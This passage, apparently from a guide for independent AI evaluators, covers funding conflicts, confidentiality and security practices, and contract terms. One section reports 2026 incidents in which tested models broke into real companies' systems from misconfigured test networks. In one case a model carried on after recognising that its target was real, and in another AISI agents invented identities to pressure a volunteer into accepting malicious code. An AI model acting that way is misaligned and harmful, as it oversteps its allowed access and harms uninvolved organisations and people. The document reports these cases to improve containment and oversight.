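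Apollo's ban on contingent fees stops a lab from paying a bonus for a favourable result. Without its ban on miscellaneous grants and investments, a lab could still pay a fixed fee and reward a mild report with a $2 million grant the following year. The requirement of fair market value stops a lab from giving the same reward through an inflated fee. But frontier evaluation has so few buyers and sellers that nobody can be sure what the market value is. Consultants' rates, which Epoch uses, are a reasonable substitute.

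These rules don't deal with repeat business. Suppose an evaluator charges a lab a fixed fee of $300,000 to test each new model and expects to test four models a year. A harsh report on the first model won't change the fee for that report, but the evaluator will lose $900,000 if the lab responds by hiring someone else for the next three. The evaluator's income for the year therefore depends on pleasing the lab, even though no contract contains a contingent fee.

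More customers would help, although labs may make that difficult. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, labs and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If that rule covered a whole organisation and not just its embedded staff, a small evaluator could end up with a single customer. A multi-year contract, with fees due even if the lab stops the work early, would protect it better than Apollo's rules alone.

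METR's policy of not charging labs is better for a public verdict on a lab's safety, because readers have one less reason to doubt the result. Charging makes more sense when the lab is the main beneficiary, such as when it wants help improving its own tests. A single project can easily combine both kinds of work, so an evaluator that does both should tell readers which parts the lab paid for.

### Commercial firms and governments

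A lab pays a commercial firm such as Accenture much as it would pay Apollo, but the firm may also have other business with the lab to protect. Press accounts of Anthropic's independence criterion differ on whether it allows a fee at all. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives receiving no funding from the lab as one example of what independence requires. Taken literally, this would exclude Accenture, which Anthropic is paying. In Clubic's version, an evaluator should not depend on the lab financially. Accenture is large enough to pass that test easily, but a small evaluator that earned half its income from Anthropic would fail it, even if its staff were more willing to criticise Anthropic.

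Government money avoids dependence on labs. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, and Epoch AI has advised the European AI Office and Britain's science ministry. But a ministry that is courting a lab's investment or using its models may not welcome an alarming report. Epoch says it cannot always publish its advice to governments on sensitive topics. A new government can also cancel a programme for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on one government for most of its budget.

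### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A fee does more damage when readers don't know about it, because they can't take it into account. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original, very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch had commissioned the problems from mathematicians and kept nearly all of them secret so that models could not learn the answers in training. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

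On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Many of the mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only then or in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about it.

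Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark, or that OpenAI could see much of it, until around o3's launch. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, and had not named the lab. He called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

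OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on them, but the agreement was only verbal. Epoch planned to keep some solutions from OpenAI so that it could check scores independently, but was still preparing this set when OpenAI announced o3's result. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the score was legitimate.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The difference does not show cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But OpenAI's access to the problems, and Epoch's silence about it, gave people a reason to doubt a result that may have been sound. The mathematicians had a separate grievance,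 since some might have declined to write problems for a lab.

Epoch afterwards disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to 50 problems from it. Epoch now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and before accepting a project it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It has continued to work with OpenAI, which its website lists as a partner in a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Continuing seems reasonable, because a lab that funds a benchmark openly and cannot see the withheld solutions has little power over the scores. An evaluator can avoid Epoch's original mistake by refusing any contract that hides the funder's identity or access to test material.

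### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Disclosing an incentive doesn't remove it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) claims that research on financial auditing shows such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. This claim is too strong, because the studies by DeFond and Kinney and their colleagues found no consistent effect from auditors' fees for non-audit work. A field experiment on pollution in India provides better evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor.

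The state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual report from an outside environmental auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested an alternative. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into a control group, which kept the existing system, and a treatment group, whose auditors' incentives they changed over two years.

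In the treatment group, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so no factory could pick a lenient one. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, set in advance to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

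Auditing under the old system was largely worthless. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with a limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

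Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditing scheme in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that an auditor's findings can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and any lab that hires an evaluator does both. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Copying only the central payment, for example, might achieve much less than copying all the changes.

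Central payment is the easiest part to transfer to AI, since it requires only a body to hold the money. Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and auditors who could all do roughly the same job, whereas there are only a handful of frontier labs, and an organisation that can test for biological weapons risk may know little about scheming. A neutral body could still choose at random among the two or three evaluators qualified to answer a particular question. Where only one is qualified, the body could at least make the appointment instead of the lab.

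Back-checks would work well for tests with a clear score. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests on the same model and compare results. The lab would have to keep that version of the model available, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face incident.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be much harder than paying people who measure chimney dust, whose readings can be checked with a second instrument. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare with, and no instrument can settle whether a model was hiding its intentions. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, both teams might learn to give the conventional answer, even though an evaluator who disagrees with everyone else about a new kind of risk may have noticed something the others missed.

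The fall in pollution may not carry over either. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report had consequences, whereas a lab that receives a critical evaluation will often face only embarrassment. AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors, who competed on price for a routine legal formality and, in many cases, evidently invented their readings. Most AI evaluators joined the field because they worry about AI, and nobody has shown that they falsify results. Their bias, if they have one, is more likely to affect how they word a conclusion or which tests they run. Better incentives should still help, but we can't infer how much from the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat.

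### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would adopt two of the Gujarat reforms: assessors would be paid centrally, and companies would not control who assesses them. The model is Germany's TÜV inspection organisations, which trace their origins to an association that over 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

Each lab would pay the fund a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. A top company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion a year would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to large American companies' audit fees. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the first money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

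The fund would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as strong security and experience of adversarial testing, and would select and pay them. After a set period with one lab, an assessor would have to move to another. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and labs that retaliated would face sanctions.

Some labs rent most of their computing power from other companies, so basing contributions on capital spending would undercharge them. The company that builds the data centre records the capital spending, while the lab records a running cost. Two labs could therefore train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts. It would be fairer to charge labs based on their total spending on computing, whether they own or rent it.

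Labs would still supply most of the money, so the fund has to weaken the connection between a lab's payment and a particular finding. Suppose five labs each contribute $20 million a year, and one leaves after a harsh report. The fund shrinks from $100 million to $80 million, and if the managers spread the loss proportionally, every evaluator loses a fifth of its income. The evaluator that wrote the report is much better off than under a direct contract, where it might have lost its only customer, but the other evaluators now have a reason to wish the report had been gentler.

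The fund does less to protect against labs acting together. If all five disliked a new type of assessment, they could threaten to stop paying unless the managers dropped it. If the labs had appointed the managers, they might not need to threaten anything. This is a practical concern because the Forum would start the fund, and its members are the companies under assessment. The precedent Koivula and Tlaie cite for independent management is the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which was initially run by an outside body, the Meridian Institute. An outside manager offers limited protection if contributors can replace it, so the founding documents would have to specify who can do so and on what grounds.

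If labs paid several years' contributions in advance, a threat to leave the fund would be less effective. A legal duty to pay would be better still. Listed companies in the United States must pay an annual fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and none can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection. A similar levy on labs would take the decision to pay away from them, but it would need legislation. Until then, a voluntary fund is better than a lab paying its own evaluator, particularly if philanthropic money keeps the fund running when a lab leaves.

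Even a fund with secure money could not force a lab to give assessors access to its systems. Labs would have to agree in advance to admit any qualified assessor the fund chose, perhaps with a right to object to individuals for stated reasons. Because they would not have picked the assessors themselves, labs would probably insist on strict security requirements for everyone on the fund's list.

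## Security and confidentiality measures to have in place first

A lab will share little until it believes the evaluator can protect what it receives, regardless of who pays for the evaluation. Confidentiality rules set out who may know something and what they may say about it, including whether a researcher may mention an unreleased model at a dinner party. Security measures stop people from getting in or taking things out without permission, for example by using a stolen password. An evaluator can be good at one and bad at the other.

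Careless talk and stolen accounts are probably the most common dangers. A dishonest employee is rarer but harder to stop, because they already have access to the material. Evaluators that test AI agents also have to consider the harm their own tests could do, because an agent that escapes a test could attack someone else from the evaluator's systems.

### How METR controls what staff know and say

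METR has published a description of its confidentiality and security programme, accurate as of 17 February 2026. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR itself. The levels apply to information about funding, policy work and relationships with labs, as well as models. Information about unreleased models is the most restricted. Only the researchers directly involved know details such as what the models can do, when METR will test them and which company made them.

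At METR, a prefix on each document and chat channel shows its confidentiality level, so staff don't have to remember it. The software also blocks anyone from sharing a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it for that. This prevents common accidents, such as sending the wrong link, but would not stop an employee from copying out the text.

METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff call the developer the "playful-panda lab". They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, so nobody has to judge who might be listening. Someone who overhears them learns that METR is testing a model, but not whose. The codename gives less protection if other clues identify the lab, such as the whole team flying to the same city that week.

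At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model and see its outputs, and they work from a private copy of METR's code. This limits what a curious colleague or a hacker with a stolen account can access. If four of METR's roughly 35 staff work on an evaluation, a hacker who steals one account at random has about an 11% chance of getting access to the outputs. A hacker who knows whom to target is much more likely to succeed, which is another reason to keep the team members' names confidential.

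New METR staff have one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. METR warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks about three labs, and the researcher truthfully answers "no" for two and "I can't comment" for the third. The journalist now knows which lab's model METR is testing. The safe reply is to decline to comment on all three. METR also warns about meeting titles shown on screens outside rooms, poor soundproofing, and prediction market bets on subjects staff may have inside knowledge of.

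METR allows its staff to comment on labs only on the basis of public information. It also asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to building a certain system, because listeners would reasonably assume that METR knew this from confidential work. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also make some of the best-informed people more cautious about criticising labs in public. Staff can still make specific criticisms, for example that a lab's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends.

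METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong. The log can reveal a pattern that no single incident would, such as several leaks through calendars. It depends on people reporting their own mistakes, so METR encourages them to flag lapses and praises careful handling. METR also checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires. These checks may reveal past dishonesty but can't predict who will become dishonest later.

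### How METR guards against theft

METR staff can sign in only with FIDO2, a standard that uses a physical key or a trusted device and works only on the genuine website. A fake login page therefore captures nothing a thief can reuse. METR's other main controls cover cases where someone gets past the login or already has an account.

| Control at METR | What it prevents or limits | What could still get through |
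|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with FIDO2 | Stolen passwords and fake login pages | Malware on a computer where someone has already signed in |
| Most services open only on approved devices | Logins from a thief's own computer | A stolen laptop that is unlocked |
| Lists of permitted programs and browser extensions | Most malicious software | A flaw in a permitted program |
| Separate permissions for each model and its transcripts | Snooping, and large losses from one hacked account | A dishonest member of the project team |
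| Extra encryption for some sensitive material | Reading it on an unauthorised device | A photograph of the screen |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Intrusions that go unnoticed for months | Theft that looks like normal work |
| Outside advice, with tests and audits at least once a year | Weaknesses that METR's own staff overlook | Faults that appear between tests |

Automated systems at METR escalate any alert still unresolved after 12 hours. This helps if someone forgets about a suspicious login, but an intruder could copy all of a project's files in much less time. The most urgent alerts need a person who can respond at once, or software that cuts off access automatically.

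Most of these controls are meant to stop leaks, intruders and dishonest staff, and would do little to contain an AI agent during a test. An evaluator that copied METR's list would still need separate measures for its test environment.

### Apollo's default of secrecy

Two months after its launch, Apollo Research (2023) published security rules that a small organisation could adopt more easily. Anyone could see public projects, all employees could see private ones, and only selected individuals could see secret ones. Every new project started as secret, and anyone who wanted to open it up had to justify doing so, because Apollo reasoned that a publication is nearly impossible to take back.

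Apollo called its approach to releasing research "differential publishing". It might share a harmless result with everyone but limit a method that could help an attacker to a few trusted people. The director normally decided how widely to share a project after consulting whoever had proposed it. This is quick, but a director who also negotiates with labs may find secrecy convenient for reasons other than security, so a second person should review the decision.

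Both organisations follow the principle of least privilege, under which people can open only what they need for their work. Apollo proposed building this into its tools, so that a researcher running a test would see "model 1" instead of the lab's name. That goes further than METR's codenames, because even the person doing the work may not know whose model it is. Researchers who own shares in a lab can't recuse themselves from testing its model if they don't know whose it is, so whoever assigns the work has to check for conflicts of interest.

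In 2023 Apollo Research declined to discuss its information security publicly. By November 2025 it listed its main types of control, including role-based access, protection for computers and email, physical security and logging, and offered partners more detail on request. METR's fuller account is more useful to small evaluators that want an example to copy. Publishing it does little to weaken METR's security, since a login key still protects an account when an attacker knows about the key.

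### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 show

A lab can ask for an outside opinion on an evaluator's security instead of relying on the evaluator's own description. Under SOC 2, a framework from the American accountants' professional body, the organisation describes its systems and controls and an accountant reports on them. Every SOC 2 report covers security. Confidentiality is optional, but an evaluator would be wise to include it. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an independent certification body checks whether the organisation meets it.

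Suppose an evaluator promises to close the accounts of departing staff within one working day. For a SOC 2 Type I report, the accountant checks that a suitable procedure exists on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant checks whether the accounts of people who left over several months were closed in time. If one stayed open for nine days, the report should list it as an exception. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor looks more at how the organisation manages such risks, including whether it noticed the late closure and corrected the cause.

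| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The controls had a suitable design on one date | The controls also worked over a period | The organisation has a system for finding, treating and reviewing security risks |
| What it does not show | Whether staff follow the controls in practice | Whether the controls will keep working, or cover every threat | That a particular lab's material is safe |
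| Typical time for a small organisation | A few months, mostly preparation | Another 3 to 12 months of operation, then the report | Often 6 to 12 months |
| How long it lasts | It describes a single date | Customers usually expect a new report each year | Three years, with yearly checks |

The organisation largely decides what each examination covers. An evaluator could get a clean report that covers its email and laptops but not its test network. A lab should therefore read the SOC 2 report, or the scope on the ISO certificate, instead of just asking whether one exists. None of the three examinations shows whether researchers reveal confidential information in social conversation.

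Prices vary too much with scope for a single figure to be reliable. Public estimates, most of them from companies that sell compliance services, commonly put a small organisation's first report or certificate in the tens of thousands of dollars. Staff time can cost as much again. If someone earning $150,000 a year spent half their time on preparation for six months, their time would cost $37,500. A new evaluator should get several quotes for the same scope before it budgets.

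METR had a SOC 2 Type I report by February 2026, but its description of its programme doesn't mention a Type II report. In November 2025, Apollo Research was working towards SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for managing AI. It described its security as "aligned with" SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, but this was its own judgement, not an auditor's. As of 24 November 2026, Apollo's blog had no post announcing that it had completed any of the three, though it may have done so without announcing it there.

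Labs don't always insist on certification. Two months after Apollo published its research with OpenAI, it described its certification as unfinished. Certification saves a lab's security team some work and reassures its lawyers, but a new organisation with good controls can open talks before it is certified.

### When tests reached real companies

A certificate for an evaluator's office systems would not have prevented the most serious failures of 2026. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks in which labs' models attempt cyberattacks. Some of these networks were connected to the real internet when they should not have been, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to get into real organisations' systems.

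In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

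Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between it and Irregular, and says neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic thinks either company could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading more of the transcripts. It decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

OpenAI (2026) blames a misconfiguration in the test environment. Irregular told it about its case on 29 July. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* reports that Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration" by the independent tester. Google was the last to confirm its involvement, in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one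 issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May and that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available. It focuses on a test in which a fictional company's name matched a real website, which Irregular's usual check had missed. Irregular maintains that the labs' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. All three may have involved the open internet connection, but changing one company name would not have prevented the other two.

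Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Every account so far comes from a company with a stake in how the public assigns blame. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its cases, initially for eight weeks.

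Whatever the labs should have done, Irregular ran the environment and was in the best position to notice traffic leaving it. The earliest incidents date from April, but Irregular didn't learn of them until Anthropic, its customer, told it on 27 July, which means its monitoring was inadequate.

In its defence, Irregular says the incidents were very hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of suspicious activity because the models were supposed to be hacking. Reading transcripts would have been a poor way to find them. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of its 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six affected runs. But monitoring network traffic mostly avoids this difficulty. In a network that should have no internet access, any connection to the outside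 is a fault, and software can block it or raise an alarm without reading the transcript.

### Tests that need the internet

Monitoring is harder when a test needs the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

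AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and nobody had been monitoring the tests themselves as they ran. AISI concedes it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

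In October three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include limiting agents to an approved list of internet addresses, reached through a monitored gateway. Evaluators should also decide in advance when to shut a test down, and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies want controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

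An evaluator should also record the exact set-up of every run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to find out, months later, whether a fault affected its tests. Without these records, an evaluator that discovers an open connection may have to warn every lab it has worked with.

Labs may forgive a lapse, particularly when they have few alternatives. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to work with Irregular, which it describes as one of the few specialists in advanced security tests for AI models. A new organisation without that reputation cannot count on the same patience.

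### Six months of preparation

A hypothetical ten-person organisation has a director, an operations manager, an engineer and seven researchers. It wants to begin talks with a lab in six months and has no written security rules. The lab could send it secrets the same day it signs a confidentiality agreement, so anything that protects those secrets must work before it signs. Formal proof for outsiders can come later, and the test environment can wait if no test starts without it.

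| Month | Work | Latest safe time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put one person in charge. List what the organisation will hold, where, and who can open it. Adopt three confidentiality levels. | Before the agreement |
| 2 | Give everyone login keys and managed, encrypted laptops. Separate administrator accounts from everyday ones. | Before the agreement |
| 3 | Create separate storage and codenames for projects. Train everyone with mock questions. | Before the agreement |
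| 4 | Build a test environment with no internet access by default, live alerts and a way to stop every run. | Before the first test of a lab's model |
| 5 | Rehearse a leak and a runaway agent. Hire an outsider to try to break in. | Rehearse the leak before the agreement and the runaway agent before the first test. The outside test can follow, but should precede the most sensitive material. |
| 6 | Write a short account of the measures and known gaps for the lab. Get quotes for a SOC 2 report. | The account before the agreement; the SOC 2 report can follow |

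Three confidentiality levels are enough for the first month. METR uses six, which allow finer distinctions, but a staff of ten is more likely to apply three correctly. The operations manager could be in charge of these measures, as long as they can overrule a researcher who finds a rule inconvenient.

Login keys are among the cheapest measures. Giving ten people a key and a spare each would cost $1,000, at $50 per key. The engineer's access is harder to control, because whoever manages the accounts can usually give themselves access to anything. A second person should approve any change to the engineer's own permissions, and the organisation should keep a copy of the logs where the engineer can't alter it.

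The first conversations with a lab can take place without an agreement if neither side reveals anything confidential, but the researchers need to know what they can't discuss. Mock questions are worth repeating just before these talks begin. If the organisation is already working with another lab, even its calendar could reveal confidential information.

The engineer should add a check to the test environment in month four. Before each run, a program tries to contact an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The check takes seconds and would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. If a test needs the internet, the program can instead check that approved addresses work and others don't. The program should save the result with the settings for that run.

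Ten people can't watch an agent around the clock, so the rehearsal in month five should include an alarm on a Saturday night, when the engineer may not answer the phone. The organisation could run agents only when somebody is on duty, or make the system stop automatically whenever an agent tries to leave the approved network. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt a harmless test, but losing a few runs would do the organisation less harm than a break-in.

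The organisation could be ready for a SOC 2 Type I examination by month six. A Type II report would arrive in month 10 or 11 if the observation period began in month seven and lasted three months, and the accountant then needed another month or two. The organisation should give the lab this timeline, because a promise of an earlier report could end up in the contract, and missing that deadline would damage trust before the work had started.

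If the engineer spends half their time on this work over the half-year and the operations manager spends a quarter, it takes 4.5 person-months. The organisation has 60 person-months available in that period, so it spends 7.5% of its staff time on preparation.

### Small and academic groups

A four-person university group would spend almost 19% of its staff time on the same work, compared with about 2% for an organisation of METR's size. Much of the work is the same at any size, because a test environment has to be just as secure for four people as for forty. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Requiring expensive security before granting any access could keep that number low, and labs would then keep choosing the same few evaluators.

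Academic groups have other difficulties because students may use their own laptops, leave after a year or two, and need publications to finish their degrees. But universities have expertise that small evaluators lack, so excluding them would be a loss.

The lab can provide the secure equipment. In 2023 Apollo suggested working in closed rooms at a lab, under constant supervision and on computers cut off from outside networks. It also offered to give labs some of its tests to run themselves. Either arrangement would spare the evaluator from storing the most valuable material. Anthropic later gave METR's embedded staff company hardware. Labs are also better able to pay for the equipment. A $200,000 secure room would be a small expense for a frontier lab but might exceed a professor's entire grant.

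But this arrangement doesn't remove the evaluator's duties. Researchers can still talk carelessly after they leave the room, and a dishonest one can misuse what they remember. The lab's equipment may also fail to contain an agent, as when OpenAI models got out of OpenAI's own test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If the evaluator designs the test and the lab hosts it, both need to know who checks the connections and who can stop a run. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows what can happen when each side assumes the set-up is safe.

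Working on the lab's equipment also gives the lab more control over the evaluation. The lab may be able to see which questions the evaluator asks and which files it opens. If the lab runs the tests itself, the evaluator has to trust that they were run correctly. The evaluator could reduce this reliance on trust by watching the runs and keeping some tests secret until the last moment. It should also get the lab to agree in advance to preserve the records and not read the evaluator's draft conclusions.

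Small groups can accept these drawbacks for some projects, particularly if a better-funded evaluator with its own systems examines the same model. A lab should also match its security requirements to the confidential material a group will hold. Two students who query a model in a supervised room need training, background checks and clear rules about what they can say, but not a SOC 2 report. If they want to take thousands of confidential transcripts back to the university, the lab can reasonably ask for much more.

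## Legal papers to prepare before negotiating

A lab puts its security demands in a contract, which it usually has ready. Its lawyers wrote that contract for companies that sell services to the lab or buy its models. An evaluator does neither in the usual sense, because it often works unpaid and writes for readers outside the lab. If the evaluator has no draft of its own, negotiations start from a contract that doesn't fit its work, and it has to argue for every exception.

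Under Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), the company's standard contract for suppliers, the contractor hands over ownership of everything it creates in connection with the work, and the results count as Anthropic's confidential information. Neither side may make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. These terms are ordinary for a firm that builds a website, but under them an evaluator's findings would belong to the company under review. There is no public evidence that METR or SecureBio signed this agreement.

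### Starting from the evaluator's own draft

METR hired the outside law firm Neal & Leroy to advise on structuring its 2026 pilot with four labs and negotiating the agreements. The firm has not said whether its advice shortened the talks, but a common draft would probably shorten them. A lawyer could then compare each lab's changes with the same text, instead of learning four contracts and finding the hidden risks in each.

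A draft written in advance also avoids a confidentiality problem. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors keep their terms confidential, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An evaluator therefore can't tell Google which clauses OpenAI accepted, but it can publish a draft it wrote before either negotiation, or send that draft to both companies.

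If a lawyer spends 40 hours on the draft at $600 an hour, it costs $24,000, or 0.8% of a $3 million annual budget. The evaluator can reuse most of the work.

A large lab may still insist on its own form. The evaluator can then use its own draft as a list of changes and put them in the statement of work, the document describing the particular project. Under Anthropic's form, the main agreement overrides a conflicting statement of work unless the statement of work names the terms it replaces and expressly states that it replaces them. The privacy and security attachment has its own priority clause, so the evaluator should name that too.

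A lab's public promises need to go into the contract as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters reported. Anthropic's form excludes reliance on any statement outside the agreement, so an evaluator that signed it unchanged could not enforce that statement.

### The main clauses

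Publication rights are usually the hardest term to settle and need their own clause. The other main clauses also affect whether an evaluator can work independently.

| Clause | Lab's usual aim | Evaluator's aim | Workable middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and access | Limit work to a named task | Follow the evidence | A fixed list of systems and dates, within which the evaluator chooses its questions |
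| Confidentiality | Cover everything for as long as possible | Clear limits and an end date | Listed categories, with two years for most and longer for trade secrets |
| Ownership | Own the work | Keep its tests and findings | Each side keeps what it brought, and the evaluator owns its tests and report |
| Liability and indemnity | Recover every loss | Survive an honest mistake | A fixed cap that insurance can cover, except for fraud and deliberate wrongdoing |
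| Insurance | Know that somebody can pay | Affordable premiums | Cover that matches the cap, with the lab paying for any extra it wants |
| Return of data | Get everything back | Keep evidence for its findings | The lab's files go back, but it preserves a sealed copy for a set period |
| Termination | Leave at any time | Finish and publish | Immediate suspension for a security breach, and 30 days' notice otherwise |
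| Disputes | Use its home courts | A quick, cheap decision | Senior staff first, then a neutral expert, with courts for emergencies |
| Reporting wrongdoing | Hear about it first | Go straight to the authorities | No notice to the lab before a report to an authority |

### Scope and access

The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* from NIST, the US standards agency, offers a model for the part of a scope clause that limits what an evaluator may do. Written for tests of companies' AI applications, it gives NIST no access to a company's IT systems beyond what the agreement authorises. The agreement does not cover administrator privileges or changes to those systems. A lab's security team will want equally clear limits.

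The evaluator needs an equally clear statement of what it will get. A schedule attached to the contract can list the model versions, documents, query limits and kinds of staff the evaluator may consult. The schedule should also extend the end date if access starts late, so that if a lab promises 20 working days of access and opens the accounts six days late, the end date moves by six days.

Within those limits, the evaluator should choose its own questions. OpenAI's plan for an alignment assessment by METR, which Mowshowitz quotes, is similar in that the two organisations agree on the training run, access and resources, and METR sets its own priorities within them.

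For tests of AI agents, the schedule should also name who checks that the environment is isolated and who can stop a run.

### What counts as confidential, and for how long

OpenAI's published excerpts come from its contracts with assessors, so they are better evidence than a supplier form. They make almost anything an assessor learns about OpenAI's business and technology confidential, along with the assessor's own work product. Confidentiality lasts two years from disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

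OpenAI lets researchers publish results from the publicly released version of a model, but results from other versions still need its written approval. Evaluators often test an early version, so their findings can stay confidential after the launch, even if the released model is nearly identical.

An evaluator should always be free to disclose that the agreement exists, who is paying and what access it received. Epoch AI stayed silent about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath because its contract lacked this exception to confidentiality.

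Anthropic's supplier form also bars contractors from sharing Anthropic's confidential information with other language model providers without consent. This is a sensible protection against leaks, but it would stop an evaluator from using a rival's model to sort thousands of transcripts. The parties can avoid an argument by agreeing on a list of permitted tools.

### Who owns the tests and results

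An evaluator's secret tests lose much of their value if the lab can train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A lab might ask to see the questions before it accepts a bad score, and the evaluator can't interpret the score without details the lab would rather withhold.

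Anthropic's form lets a contractor keep what it owned beforehand. But Anthropic gets a permanent licence to any of this material that the contractor includes in its deliverables, or that Anthropic needs in order to use the deliverables. An evaluator that attached its full question set to a report could therefore lose control of the questions. Evaluators should instead deliver results and a few sample questions, and get a written promise that the lab will not train on the rest.

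OpenAI's excerpts let assessors use their work for research and education, but not commercially. This would suit METR but seriously restrict Apollo Research, which sells monitoring software and might want to use a detection method it developed during an evaluation. Apollo and OpenAI could agree that Apollo owns general methods and OpenAI owns anything that reveals details of its systems.

### A worked example of liability

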